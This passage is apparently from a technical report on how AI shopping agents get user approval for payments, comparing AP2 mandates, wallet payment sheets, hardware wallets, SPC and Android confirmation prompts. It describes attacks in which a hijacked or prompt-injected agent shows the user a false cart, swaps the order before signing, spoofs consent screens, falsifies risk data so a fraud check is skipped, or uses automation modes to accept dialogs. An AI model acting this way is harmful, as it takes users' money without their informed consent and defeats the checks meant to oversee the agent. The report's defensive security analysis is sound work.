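The agent sends the two mandates to different companies. The merchant gets the checkout mandate. The wallet and the payment processor get the payment mandate, as does the card network if it takes part. Suppose the cart also contains the $15 bean subscription, so that the user owes $95 today:

| Information | Checkout mandate, for the merchant | Payment mandate, for the payment side |
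|---|---|---|
| Items | Grinder, $80; beans, $15 | None |
| Total | $95 | $95 |
| Payee | The shop's name and website | The shop's name, and its website if supplied |
| Card | Not in AP2's example | A description, such as the last four digits |
| Link between them | Hash of the signed order | The same hash |

AP2 divides the data this way for privacy, so that a card company doesn't automatically learn what people buy. As a result, the payment side can't see the beans and can check only that somebody authorised $95 to this shop. AP2 allows companies to share more under separate agreements but doesn't define how.

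AP2's pages differ on how to stop outsiders from guessing the items behind the hash. The core specification requires a merchant signature with a random element, while the security page also allows another method if the order itself contains enough unpredictable data. UCP notes the inconsistency and argues that its unique checkout identifiers are already unpredictable enough.

If the user later disputes the charge, the payment company can rejoin the mandates by using the shared hash to ask the merchant or the agent for the matching checkout mandate. AP2 says an automated way to do this would be very useful, but version 0.2 doesn't specify one.

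### What *Beyond the Mandate* tested

Aviv and colleagues looked for ways an AP2 purchase can go wrong even when its signatures are valid. They considered five architectures, because AP2 leaves companies free to arrange their software. In the simplest, one shopping agent deals with one merchant agent. Another gives each side its own server of software tools, and a third splits each agent into several specialised ones. In the remaining two, a marketplace stands in front of many sellers, or the shopper and merchant share a tool server.

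For each architecture, they worked through who might attack, at which point, with what access and for what purpose, and catalogued 48 threats. To test the catalogue, they ran a separate automated threat-modelling tool on the same protocol. The tool found 32 of the 48 threats at least in part, and none that the catalogue lacked. Two outside annotators then agreed that the other 16 were valid and distinct.

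Aviv and colleagues scored each threat with the formula

score = 0.97 × (B + A) / 2,

where B is a conventional severity score from 0 to 10, and A adds up ten factors specific to agents, such as autonomy and use of tools, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The 0.97 reflects that the attacks are demonstrations and not yet seen in real use. A score of 7.0 or more counts as high. Misleading text that reaches the agent before the user signs, for example, has B = 8.3 and A = 6.5, which gives 7.2. Eight of the 48 threats reached the high band in at least one architecture. Eight independent raters then scored a sample of 25 threats between them, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original score.

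No complete public AP2 system existed, so the researchers built a testbed of their own and carried out five demonstrations that together cover the eight high threats. Two of these can remove the protection that the mandates are supposed to provide:

- An attacker answers the agent's search for a merchant with an address in which the digit 1 replaces the letter l. The agent accepts it as a match and falls back to AP2 version 0.1, without the later defences against reuse of a mandate.
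- A fraudster with a stolen card runs a shopping agent that fills in the payment mandate's risk data. It enters a low risk score and a false note that the cardholder has already passed an extra check, so the payment processor skips the one-time code that would have stopped the fraud.

AP2 describes risk data as signals that the trusted surface collects. But Aviv and colleagues found that in the reference software, the shopping agent fills in the risk data field and nobody verifies where the values came from.

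The demonstrations are good evidence that such attacks are possible when a system has these weaknesses. They don't show how common the weaknesses will be in commercial products. They also don't show whether a card network or bank would stop the payment later, because the testbed ended where AP2 ends.

### Five ways to sign something the user did not see

The catalogue includes several display failures, but none is among the eight high threats, probably because of the scoring formula. Even with the maximum conventional severity of 10, a threat needs at least 4.5 points for agent-specific factors to reach the high band at 7.0. A fault in the ordinary code of a payment screen would probably earn few of those points, however much money it cost the user. A medium or low rating is therefore weak evidence that these failures are minor.

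*The summary differs from the signed fields.* In a sample request in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent sends the wallet two objects. One defines the confirmation screen, with a merchant name, an amount and a table of goods. The other contains the mandates to sign. The two agree in the sample, but the agent writes both, so a hijacked agent could put "Coffee grinder, $80" in the display object and the $95 order with the beans in the mandates. The merchant would find that the hash matches its current cart and accept. AP2 requires the surface to display the mandate content, so a wallet that showed the agent's table without comparing it to the mandates would not comply. But the sample doesn't include this comparison, and a developer who copied the sample could easily leave the comparison out.

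*The screen and the verifier receive different values.* AP2's mandates use a format in which a signed document can contain hashes in place of some fields, so the holder can reveal each field only to those who need it. Aviv and colleagues warn that an agent could reveal one value to the trusted surface while a merchant or wallet later uses another. With the grinder, the agent might show the surface the order C80 next to the hash H120. A surface that doesn't calculate the hash itself would display $80 and sign an approval for $120. This fault may be easy to find in advance. The researchers' security scanner detected a planted example in all five runs by inspecting source code and configuration, though its two language-model components missed it every time.

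*The cart changes between review and signature.* The user reviews an $80 order, and the agent replaces it with a $120 order just before the surface signs. The merchant's hash comparison can catch only changes made after signing, so it misses this one because the signature already covers the $120 order.

A decoy can cover the real consent screen, so that when the user approves a harmless purchase on the decoy, the real screen underneath records approval of a different mandate. The user never sees the real screen, even if it displays every field correctly.

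The Model Context Protocol lets a tool server ask the user a question through the agent's application. A malicious server can make that question look like an AP2 consent screen. The user believes they have approved a purchase on the trusted surface, but the surface has no record of it. In a dispute, nobody can establish what the user saw or agreed to.

### Signing only what the screen rendered

Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface sign "only the bytes it rendered". They suggest this as part of the remedy for an attack on a camera purchase that the user approved in advance, but it also suits a finished cart. For the grinder, a surface could apply it like this:

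1. Verify the merchant's signature on the order and calculate the order's hash.
2. Take the items, total and payee for the screen from that order, and ignore any display text from the agent.
3. Build both mandates from the same copy of the order, and stop if the agent's version has a different amount, payee or hash.
4. Lock that copy while the user reads, then sign it and nothing else.

Step 2 puts the beans on the screen, because they are in the order the merchant signed. Step 3 catches the $80 order paired with the $120 hash. Step 4 prevents a late substitution, because the surface signs only the order the user reviewed and the merchant then rejects any newer cart. Signing only that order matters because the standard behind AP2's sample request lets a wallet sign additional transaction data. A wallet could therefore sign the display object and the mandates together, and the signature would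 still cover an order the user never saw.

The remedy doesn't stop a decoy or a look-alike prompt, because a surface can render the right bytes where the user isn't looking. A merchant also can't tell from a mandate whether the surface followed these steps, because the signature is equally valid either way. The merchant therefore depends on whoever vouches for the surface, either the organisation that issued the user's credential or the agent's provider.

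### What a valid signature does not prove

In a dispute under AP2, an investigator recalculates the hashes and checks the mandates against signed receipts from the merchant and the payment processor. If everything matches, AP2 treats the mandates as usable "evidence as to what the user, and each role saw". That overstates the evidence about the user, because the hashes and signatures prove only that someone's software signed a particular order with a particular key. They are evidence of what the user saw only if the surface displayed that order faithfully, and of the user's consent only if nobody else could trigger a signature with that key.

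A swapped payee and a misleading product description also get past these checks, because a dishonest seller can sign its own order. On a marketplace, the mandate may name only the marketplace, so the seller who set the price and ships the grinder doesn't appear in the signed record. Aviv and colleagues therefore list this as a separate threat.

A purchase can also go through when prompt injection has led the agent to choose a poor product. AP2 treats this as an accepted risk and uses preset limits to contain the damage. But those limits apply only to open mandates, so they don't protect a user who approves a finished cart.

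## Wallet payment sheets and physical approval buttons

A valid AP2 signature doesn't prove that a person approved the purchase. Apple Pay and cryptocurrency hardware wallets provide better evidence by requiring a physical action, such as a button press, before their secure hardware releases a payment. With Apple Pay, the phone's ordinary software draws the screen beside the button, while a hardware wallet has its own screen.

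### An Apple Pay purchase, step by step

A payment sheet is the panel that a wallet opens over a shop's page or app to show a payment and ask for approval. Behind Apple's sheet are two pieces of secure hardware. The Secure Enclave, a subsystem isolated from the phone's main processor, checks the user's face, fingerprint or passcode. The Secure Element is a chip that holds the payment credentials. Suppose the agent has put the $80 grinder in a cart on the shop's website and the user pays on an iPhone with Face ID:

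1. The shop's page creates a payment request with the charges, the total and the business name.
2. iOS opens the sheet. The shop's server, using a certificate that Apple issued to it, asks Apple's server for a session for this payment. iOS enables the sheet once the page hands that session over, according to Apple's *onvalidatemerchant*.
3. The user reads the sheet, double-presses the side button and looks at the phone.
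4. The Secure Enclave sends the Secure Element a signed message authorising the payment.
5. The Secure Element creates encrypted payment data. Apple's servers check that it contains the one-time value they issued for this payment, then re-encrypt it with the merchant's key.
6. The merchant decrypts the data, compares it with the order and submits the payment.

Within an app, the session is unnecessary because Apple gives each app permission to request payments only for particular merchant identifiers.

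Apple's software draws the sheet, but whoever wrote the request supplies the words and figures. Apple's *paymentSummaryItems* tells developers to provide a list of charges ending with the grand total. That total should equal the sum of the other entries, and its label should be the name of the company receiving the money. In Apple's sample code, a $12.75 subtotal and a $2.00 discount give a total of $10.75, labeled "My Company Name".

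If the shop's own code writes the request, a hijacked agent can't edit it, but a shopping agent's app might write the request instead. Apple's *PKPaymentRequest* includes a yes-or-no flag for requests that a "delegated entity" makes on a merchant's behalf, but the flag can't show whether the delegate described the purchase correctly. If a language model fills in the labels, they fail the field-provenance test even though Apple draws the sheet. The total is safer because it also goes into the payment data. An app could mislabel the $95, but it couldn't show $80 and obtain payment data for $95.

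### Why the sheet may not list the goods

Apple's *Checkout and payment*, its design guidance for merchants, advises against using line items to list products. The lines are for extra charges, discounts, donations and future payments. aestes (2018) described the same policy in a discussion of web payment standards and added that Firefox's payment prompt seemed intended to work differently. If the grinder shop follows Apple's advice, a cart containing the grinder and the beans may appear on the sheet as a $95 subtotal and a $95 total, with neither product named.

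Subscriptions are an exception. On the web, Apple lets a merchant add a start date, an end date and a payment interval to a line on the payment sheet, so the sheet could show the beans as $15 every month. An honest shop's code would add that line whether or not the agent had mentioned the beans in the chat. But the sheet shows that a charge is recurring only if the merchant declares it. Users can also notice the subscription later in the Wallet app, where Apple lists subscriptions and other preauthorised payments and lets people revoke them.

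Apple redesigned the sheet in 2026, and users can now swipe between cards and see their balances and rewards. Christoffel reports in *iOS 27 gives Apple Pay its best upgrade in years with redesign* that the sheet also shows more at once, including the shipping method and the delivery and billing addresses. That could help a user notice that an agent has sent the grinder to the wrong address. It doesn't help the user check the beans if merchants keep products off the sheet.

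### What the button proves

Apple calls the physical confirmation "secure intent". *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave that bypasses the operating system and the main processor. Apple designed it so that software can't fake a press, even if it fully controls the kernel, the core of the operating system. The button is the side button on iPhones and iPads with Face ID and the top button on the Vision Pro headset. On devices with Touch ID, the fingerprint scan is the confirmation.

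An on-screen button would be weaker than a physical one. Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021) explains that anything on the screen is only as secure as the operating system, so malware could in theory fake a tap. A shopping agent that operates the phone's screen could tap the button without any malware.

But the button press contains no information about the price. According to Apple, the message that the Secure Enclave signs for the Secure Element covers the type of authentication (such as a fingerprint or passcode) and the type of transaction (contactless or in an app). iOS displays the $80 on the screen, so malware that had taken over iOS might show a false total and wait for the user to press the real button.

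This gap matters less for shopping agents than it might seem, because hijacking a model doesn't give the attacker control of iOS. That would take a separate, much harder attack. The sheet is therefore a strong trusted surface against a hijacked agent running in an ordinary app.

The Centro Criptológico Nacional's *Certification Report* covers an independent evaluation of Apple Pay on a third-generation iPhone SE running iOS 18.4. The Spanish agency's evaluation was at level EAL2, the second-lowest of seven standard levels, with two additions. The security target, in which Apple (2025) defined what the evaluators should examine, includes the software that draws the interface but excludes the iOS kernel. The certificate is therefore weak evidence of how Apple Pay would behave on a phone whose kernel an attacker controlled.

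Even with perfect hardware, a button press shows only that someone acted at the device in response to the payment sheet's prompt. Together with a face or fingerprint check, it is good evidence that the device's owner, or someone the owner enrolled, approved a payment. It doesn't show that this person read the total, recognised the payee or knew what was in the cart.

### What Apple's payment data binds

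European payment rules require dynamic linking, which means that an approval code is valid only for the amount and payee shown to the payer. Apple's security target claims this property for Apple Pay. Apple's *Payment token format reference* shows how the data supports the claim:

| Part of the purchase | How the payment data covers it |
|---|---|
| Amount and currency | The encrypted data contains both |
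| Payee | Apple encrypts the data for one merchant's key |
| Order | A hash covers an order number or other data, if the merchant supplies it |
| Goods, quantities and subscription terms | No fields |

A signature covers the encrypted data, the transaction identifier and the optional order hash. An agent that carried the data from the phone to the merchant couldn't change the amount from $80 to $120, and a different shop couldn't decrypt the data. Apple tells merchants to reject a payment they have already processed and to treat a payment as a possible replay if its signing time and transaction time differ by more than five minutes.

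The merchant has to make these comparisons, as it does under AP2, although a payment processor that decrypts the data can also make them. The issuer receives a one-time code, the payment cryptogram, which the Secure Element calculates from a secret key, a transaction counter and other inputs. Apple says these other inputs depend on the payment scheme, and the amount isn't among the examples it gives. Some issuers may therefore be unable to detect a higher charge from the code alone.

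Shops should use the optional order hash more often in agent purchases. If the shop hashes the complete cart, the payment data covers the goods, including the beans, as well as the total, but if it hashes only an order number, someone could still change what that order contains. The hash doesn't add the beans to the payment sheet in either case.

Apple Pay can also move the approval to a device other than the agent's computer. A purchase that starts on a Mac can finish on a nearby iPhone or Apple Watch, and the devices use Bluetooth to confirm they are close together. With other browsers and computers, the user scans a code and pays on the iPhone. An agent running the browser then has no access to the approval button. But the purchase details on the phone still come from the website in that browser, so the second device protects the approval better than the accuracy of those details.

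### Google Pay and PayPal

Google Pay's sheet works similarly. The merchant supplies the total and, optionally, a name, and Google displays both. If Google doesn't recognise the merchant, the sheet reads "Pay Unverified Merchant". This warning helps against a hastily built fake shop, but not against a dishonest seller that has registered.

PPC Land's *Google Pay API adds recurring deferred and auto reload transaction types* reports that Google's sheet can now also show a subscription's billing schedule and amounts. Before this, a subscription looked like any other payment. As with Apple, the user can see the recurring charge only if the merchant declares it.

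The larger difference is that Google's sheet doesn't require a hardware button like Apple's. An online Google Pay purchase ends with a tap or click on the sheet, sometimes with a screen lock or fingerprint check as well. Software that controls the pointer could therefore complete the purchase when no further check follows. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, whether one follows depends on which card number Google returns. If it returns a substitute number tied to the device, with a cryptogram, the payment goes through without an additional challenge. If it returns the actual card number, the merchant or its payment provider must run 3-D Secure, a check by the card's issuer.

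PayPal's approval screen is a page on its site or in its app. The merchant creates an order, PayPal shows it, and the buyer logs in and presses a button on the page. The merchant must give an amount but may leave out the list of items. If it includes one, PayPal checks that the figures add up, so a merchant that lists an $80 grinder in a $95 order must account for the other $15. The merchant can also have the page show a brand name instead of the business name on its PayPal account.

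So PayPal's screen can show more of the cart than Apple's guidance allows. PayPal also moves the money, so it is well placed to refuse a charge that exceeds the order it displayed. But an ordinary click on its page is weaker evidence that a person acted than Apple's double press, especially when the agent operates the browser and the user is already logged in. Logging in with a passkey and a fingerprint narrows this difference if PayPal requires it at the time of the purchase.

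### A separate screen with its own buttons

A cryptocurrency hardware wallet is a small device that stores private keys and has its own screen and buttons, or a touchscreen. A computer or phone prepares a transaction and sends it to the device. The device displays the transaction and, once the user approves it there, signs it without revealing the key to the computer. Malware on the computer can't press the button or draw on the screen.

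Approval on a device that both signs and controls the display is stricter than Apple Pay. In principle, this fixes the gap between iOS's screen and the Secure Enclave, but the display is useful only if the device can show what it is about to sign in terms the user can understand.

A simple payment is easy to explain because it has an amount and a recipient. But many transactions on Ethereum and similar blockchains are instructions to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Suppose the user pays for the grinder with 80 USDC, a digital token worth about $80. The instruction starts with the code `a9059cbb`, which selects a transfer function, followed by the recipient's address and the amount. The amount is given in millionths of a USDC, so it is 80,000,000, which the device receives in hexadecimal as `4c4b400`, padded with zeros. Software that knows the contract can display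 all this as "Send 80 USDC", but other software may show only the raw data or a hash.

Approving data that the device can't show in readable form is called blind signing. The button press and the signature are genuine, but the user has to rely on the computer to explain what the transaction does, much as someone in a chat relies on an agent's summary.

### How the Bybit theft got past hardware wallets

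On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after several people had signed, and its staff signed with hardware devices.

Sygnia and Verichains, two security companies that investigated for Bybit, traced the attack to the web interface of Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet. Safe said the attackers had compromised one of its developers' computers. The theft then worked like this:

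1. Two days before the theft, the attackers altered the code that Safe's website delivered to its users. The added code acted only on transactions from selected wallets, including Bybit's.
2. Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets. The website showed them that transfer.
3. When the staff went to sign, the altered code sent a different transaction to their devices.
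4. The devices couldn't show the transaction's effect in plain language, and the staff approved it.
5. The transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers, who then emptied it.

About two minutes later, the attackers removed their code from Safe's website.

Several people deliberately and physically approved a transaction on their hardware devices, but all of them authorised something other than what they had read. Nobody forged a signature or stole a key from a device. Adding signers didn't help because they all relied on the same website for the description. A second computer that independently calculated the hash of the intended transfer would have produced a different hash from the one on the devices, but someone would have had to compare the two to notice.

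The case closely parallels a purchase by a shopping agent, with Safe's website in the role of the agent's summary and the hardware device in the role of the trusted surface. Few attackers would build something this elaborate for a small purchase. But a hijacked agent doesn't need to break into anyone's website to show a false description, because it already writes the description.

### Readable signing with ERC-7730

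The hardware wallet maker Ledger proposed ERC-7730 in 2024 as a format for describing how wallets should display smart-contract transactions. A contract's developer publishes a file whose three main parts identify the contract and the blockchain, give general information such as the owner's name, and specify which fields to show and how to format them. For the grinder payment, a wallet would use the file to turn `4c4b400` into "80 USDC" and label the address as the recipient.

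The file doesn't change what the device signs. The wallet reads the same bytes that the signature will cover, so a hijacked agent can't supply a more innocent description. In this respect ERC-7730 resembles the proposal by Aviv and colleagues to sign only what the screen rendered. But a mistaken or malicious file could label a dangerous field as harmless, so wallets need a trusted way to review files and deliver them to the device.

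In the Bybit theft, the attackers had given the function in their malicious contract the ordinary name `transfer`, so a wallet that translated only function names might have shown something reassuring. An ERC-7730 file applies only to the contracts it lists. A reviewed collection of files would presumably have had none for the attackers' contract, and the signers might have seen a warning where they expected a readable transfer. The standard would have helped prevent the theft if the device had refused to continue, or if the staff had been so used to readable transactions that an unreadable one alarmed them. It would have helped much less if blind signing had remained a normal part of their work.

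### The grinder purchase in each wallet

For the hardware wallet, the table assumes that the user pays in USDC and that the device can show the payment in readable form.

| Test case | Apple Pay | Google Pay or PayPal | Hardware wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden item | Shows $95, and the monthly charge if the merchant declares it | Google Pay is similar; PayPal can also list the beans | Shows 95 USDC but no goods |
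| Swapped payee | Missed if a registered seller uses a convincing name | Missed for the same reason, though Google may flag an unrecognised seller | Missed unless a reliable source links the address to a name |
| Changed cart | A new total fails if the merchant or processor checks it | Depends on whoever enforces the approved amount | A new amount or recipient makes the signature invalid |
| Steered choice | Shows $120 | Shows $120 | Shows 120 USDC |

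The hardware wallet gives the most protection when the cart changes after approval. The blockchain checks the signature, so no merchant or processor can take 120 USDC on an approval for 80. It is weakest at describing the purchase, because a token transfer contains no list of goods. For the bean subscription, the user would either approve a payment every month or grant an allowance, which lets a contract take tokens later up to a set limit. A readable screen should show that limit, since an unlimited allowance could cost the user far more than the price of the beans.

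Apple's merchant validation gives limited protection against a swapped payee. It shows that the website holds a certificate Apple issued for a registered domain. This can stop one site from using another's registration, but a look-alike seller can register its own domain and name. Apple asks merchants to use the name that will appear on customers' card statements, and asks marketplaces to name both themselves and the actual seller.

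No wallet here can correct a steered choice either, since none has any information about the $80 grinder.

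## Browser and operating-system payment prompts

Apple's and Google's payment sheets cover only payments through their own wallets. *Secure Payment Confirmation* (SPC), a draft web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), lets any card issuer have the browser display a purchase and collect the user's approval with a passkey. The latest draft is from 2026.

### From enrolment to approval

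The user first registers a passkey with the issuer, which can happen during a purchase. The shop opens the issuer's page in a frame. The issuer checks the user's identity, for example with a code sent by text message, and offers to create a passkey for later payments. The issuer can let other websites request signatures from this passkey, so the user can register once and pay at any shop that supports SPC.

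Suppose the user has done this, and the agent has put the $80 grinder in a cart on the shop's website:

1. The shop's server tells the issuer about the purchase. The issuer replies with a random challenge and the identifiers of the user's passkeys.
2. The shop's page passes both to the browser, along with the total, the payee and a description of the card.
3. The browser shows the total, the payee and the card in its own dialog.
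4. The user accepts and unlocks the passkey, for instance with a fingerprint.
5. The browser includes the displayed details in the data that the passkey signs, and returns the result to the shop.
6. The shop forwards the result to the issuer, which checks the signature and the details before approving the charge.

Browsers can choose their own layout for the payment dialog. The shop's page can't skip the dialog, and scripts on the page can't alter the data the browser prepares for signing.

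### What the browser checks and what the issuer checks

The browser draws the dialog, but the page that requests it supplies most of the facts:

| Signed detail | Supplied by | What the browser does |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and currency | The calling page | Displays them |
| Payee's name, web address or both | The calling page | Requires at least one, and accepts only secure (HTTPS) addresses |
| Card's name, picture and optional details | The calling page | Tries to load the picture, and can refuse the request if that fails |
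| Logos of companies handling the payment | The calling page | May leave some out, and records which ones it showed |
| Address of the calling page | The browser | Adds it to the signed data |

The issuer, not these checks, must establish that $80 is the amount the shop will charge. W3C requires the issuer to compare the total, the payee, the card and the address of the calling page with what it expected. In W3C's example, a dishonest merchant tells the issuer that a purchase costs $100 but has the browser display $1. The user approves $1, so the signed data contains $1, and the issuer can see that the amounts differ.

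This is an advantage over Apple Pay, where some issuers may be unable to detect a higher charge from the one-time code alone. It also helps against a hijacked agent that can run scripts in the shop's page. The agent might change the amount in the request to the browser, but the issuer would still have the amount the shop sent.

### Why a passkey login is not enough

Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) builds on WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. The *FIDO Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (Lindemann and Leddy, 2020) distinguishes authenticating a session from confirming that a transaction is what the user intended. An ordinary passkey login only authenticates the session.

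An issuer could put "$80 to the coffee shop" inside the challenge so that the passkey's signature covers it, but WebAuthn has no screen that shows the challenge to the user. *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a slide deck by the Swiss security company cnlab, lists among WebAuthn's limits that users don't know in detail what they are confirming. Blind signing on a hardware wallet has the same problem.

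Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) also labels its signatures as payments. W3C describes an attack in which a fake shop gets the user to approve a payment, then sends the signature to the bank's login page. A bank that checked only the signature would log the attacker in to the user's account. The bank can prevent this by checking the label or by using separate passkeys for payments and logins.

### Keys bound to one browser

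Many passkeys synchronise across a user's devices, so a valid signature doesn't show which device the user had. Some regulators want evidence that the user had a particular device, so Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) lets the browser create a second key pair, a *browser-bound key*, whose private key never leaves that device. This private key signs the same payment details as the passkey.

The issuer stores the public key and can recognise the browser next time. If the user pays from a new laptop with a synchronised passkey, the signature comes with an unfamiliar browser-bound key, and the issuer may want a further check. The second signature is evidence about the device, but adds no evidence that the user read the total.

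Darwin Yang, a Chromium developer, reported in a message quoted by Jacobs (2026) that these keys had fully launched on macOS and Windows. Secure hardware isn't always available to hold them. According to Chromium's *Intent to Ship* for a new capability check, websites wanted to know in advance whether it was available, because otherwise they had to take users through the whole dialog and then discard the result.

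### The refreshed dialog and its limited use

Chrome 139 brought a new version of the dialog to Android in 2025, and the desktop version followed in 2026. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) lists the changes, which include the payment companies' logos and a second line for card details. Chrome can also now report to the shop whether the user cancelled the purchase or only wanted to approve it another way. Earlier versions returned the same result for both. This matters for agents because a shop that can't distinguish a refusal from a technical problem may offer another way to pay.

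A reviewer asked whether users could tell that the logos came from the merchant. Stephen McGruer, a Chrome engineer, replied that an attacker gains little from misleading content, since the signed data is useless without a real transaction and the payment companies can inspect it. This is persuasive about attackers outside the payment system, but less so about a look-alike shop with a genuine merchant account, which can display its own details accurately and collect the $80.

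SPC works only in browsers based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and only on Android, Windows and macOS. In 2025, Chromium's developers expected this to continue for the foreseeable future, and the developers of Firefox and Safari had not settled on a position. The draft can't advance to the next stage of standardisation without two independent implementations that work together. In the August minutes of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026), McGruer said SPC usage was "mostly for pilots". One intended use is within 3-D Secure, and Ravelin's *Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) Overview* describes SPC there as an alternative to typing a one-time code.

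### The proposal to let WebAuthn show any text

Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) handles only payments. A more general design would let any website send a short text, such as "Pay $80 for one coffee grinder", for the user to confirm with a passkey. WebAuthn once had an extension for this, but browsers didn't support it. Waite argued in 2021 that putting a website's own text into a browser or operating-system prompt was "a recipe for user confusion", and suggested structured fields for payments instead.

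Lindemann (2024) made another proposal in *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*. A security key with a screen could display the transaction text itself and include it in the data it signed. If the key had no screen, the browser would display the text and record it, much as SPC does. The first arrangement is stronger because the same device displays the text and holds the signing key, as in a hardware wallet.

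One participant in the discussion of *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation* said browser makers accept SPC but resist this proposal because SPC has narrow fields that the browser presents as a payment. Free text, the participant said, would need a lot of design work before users understood that they were signing something as well as logging in. The working group closed the proposal in April 2025. *Re-Open "confirmation" discussion (see PR#2020)* (Lindemann, 2025) raised it again that October at the request of the FIDO2 working group, which develops passkey standards.

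The idea has not been abandoned, but shops can't use it. W3C has since published WebAuthn Level 3, and PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* reports that new features will go into Level 4.

### Android Protected Confirmation

In 2018, Google built Android Protected Confirmation into Android 9. This prompt can display arbitrary text and runs in the phone's trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the system that Android can't control. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes the prompt as reliable even if an attacker has taken over Android's kernel. This addresses the gap in Apple Pay, where ordinary iOS software draws the price beside a secure button.

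Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* describes the procedure. An app first creates a key that works only for text the user has confirmed, and sends certificates that prove this to the issuer. For the grinder, the app passes the prompt a one-time number from the issuer and the text "Pay $80 to the coffee shop". The isolated software displays the text. If the user confirms it, the key signs the text and the number, and the issuer checks both.

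The app still chooses the text, so a hijacked agent inside the app could supply false text. But the signature covers the words on the screen, so if the text is "Pay $80" and the charge is $95, the issuer receives proof that the user approved $80. Android's documentation calls it vital to check the text, because that is all the user has approved.

The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation implementation* requires phone makers that offer the prompt to keep notifications from covering the text and to make the buttons ignore input for at least the first second. If the text doesn't fit on the screen, the phone must cancel the transaction, so nobody can hide a subscription below the last visible line.

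Few companies adopted Android Protected Confirmation. The first phones with the feature were Google's Pixel 3 and 3 XL, according to Android Developers Blog's *Android Protected Confirmation* (2018). Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una protección de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported that Google was considering withdrawing it because few phone makers had adopted it. According to Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*, each phone maker had to write and maintain its own display code for the isolated environment, with no shared version to copy, and few app developers used the result. The suggested replacement was a key that requires a fingerprint or similar check, which Google acknowledged was less secure.

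The present status of Android Protected Confirmation is unclear. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* contains a change that removed deprecation notices and described the deprecation as partial and inadvertent. That doesn't show that Google decided to revive the feature. Android's developer reference still described it in February 2026, and the Android Open Source Project still includes its hardware interface in a release of Android 16. An app can check whether a particular phone supports the prompt, but a shop can't assume that a customer's phone will.

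The prompt may also be unavailable while accessibility services are running. Some phone agents use those services to read and operate the screen, so they could make the prompt unavailable without any hostile intent.

### Digital payment credentials on Android

Android's newer approach relies on wallet apps that hold digital credentials, including digital payment credentials. AP2's code includes an Android example. *AP2 Sample* describes a merchant agent and a shopping assistant that uses Google's Gemini model to find products. In the example, the user authorises the payment with a digital payment credential.

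Android Developers' *Request a digital credential* explains that Android displays the available credentials and, after the user picks one, the wallet app that holds it shows its own consent screen and produces the response. Android Developers' *Digital credentials* calls this wallet confirmation "cryptographically bound". The binding ties the approval to a transaction but doesn't establish that the wallet described the transaction correctly.

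That depends on whether the wallet builds its screen from the merchant's signed order or from the agent's own table of goods, which is the weakness in AP2's sample request. A wallet that used the signed order would show the beans, so this design can reveal more than SPC can.

Google's *High assurance digital credentials on Android* argues for hardware that ties credentials to explicit human confirmation, so that software can't silently act for users. Hardware can protect the key and check for a fingerprint, but an ordinary wallet app would still draw the list of goods. This arrangement protects well against a hijacked shopping agent, but is weaker than Protected Confirmation if an attacker controls Android. Challen (2026), in *Digital payment credentials*, reports that EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for card payments, is developing a common format.

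### What the prompts reveal about the grinder

| Test case | SPC | Android Protected Confirmation | Android digital payment credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden item | Shows $95 but no items | Exposed if the text lists the beans and their monthly charge | Exposed if the wallet shows the merchant's full order |
| Swapped payee | Missed if a registered seller uses a convincing name and address | Missed if the text repeats the false name | Missed unless the wallet has a verified name |
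| Changed cart | A $120 charge fails if the issuer compares totals | A $120 charge fails if the issuer checks the text | Fails if the merchant checks an AP2 mandate against its cart |
| Steered choice | Shows $120 | Shows $120 if the text includes the price | Shows $120 |

The Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) dialog shows the total but not the items, so the only sign of the hidden item is an extra $15, which the user may put down to tax and delivery. If the shop offers the first bag of beans free, the total stays at $80 and the dialog gives no sign of later charges, because SPC has no field for a recurring charge. Without an item list, SPC also can't detect a shop that swaps the grinder for a different $80 product after approval.

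Vasilii Trofimchuk of the payments company Block proposed adding line items to what Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) displays and what the user signs, partly because of agent purchases. In the minutes of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2025), Gustavo Kok of Netflix objected that this would put too much into SPC, and preferred to separate the order from the payment, as the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does. The July 2026 SPC draft still has no line items. Kok's approach avoids sending the shopping list to the issuer, but the user then needs another trusted surface to see the items. SPC's payee and total are enough for dynamic linking, but not for checking what an agent has put in a cart.

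### When the agent's browser is somewhere else

Many agents use a browser on a company's server, while the user's passkey is on a phone. The SPC dialog would open on the server, and SPC currently accepts only passkeys available on the device that runs the browser, so it couldn't use the one on the phone. The shop would then have to use another check, such as a one-time code or the bank's app.

Copying the passkey to the server would be a poor solution, because it would put the means of approval in the same place as the agent's browser. SPC has a test mode that lets automation software accept the dialog as if a user had read it. Browsers should allow this only during automated testing, but many agents control their browsers with the same kind of software. If an agent's software could accept the dialog this way, the passkey would be the main remaining safeguard.

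The July minutes of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026) record a proposal to let users choose a passkey on a phone or security key when the browser finds none on the device they are using. By August the group had written proposals for a wider range of passkeys, but McGruer would not promise even a prototype.

Even with a connection to the phone, the phone would not show the price. In the March minutes of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026), John Bradley of the security-key maker Yubico explained that the first browser collects all the payment data, and that the phone's passkey software has nowhere to put it. The user would read "$80" in a video feed from the server and then unlock a passkey on the phone. Some banks had already objected that a hijacked browser could exploit such an arrangement.

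Bradley suggested that the phone could instead show the payment and create the signed record itself. The user would then read the amount and approve it on a device the agent doesn't control, as people already do in their banks' apps.

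## Approval in the bank's app through 3-D Secure

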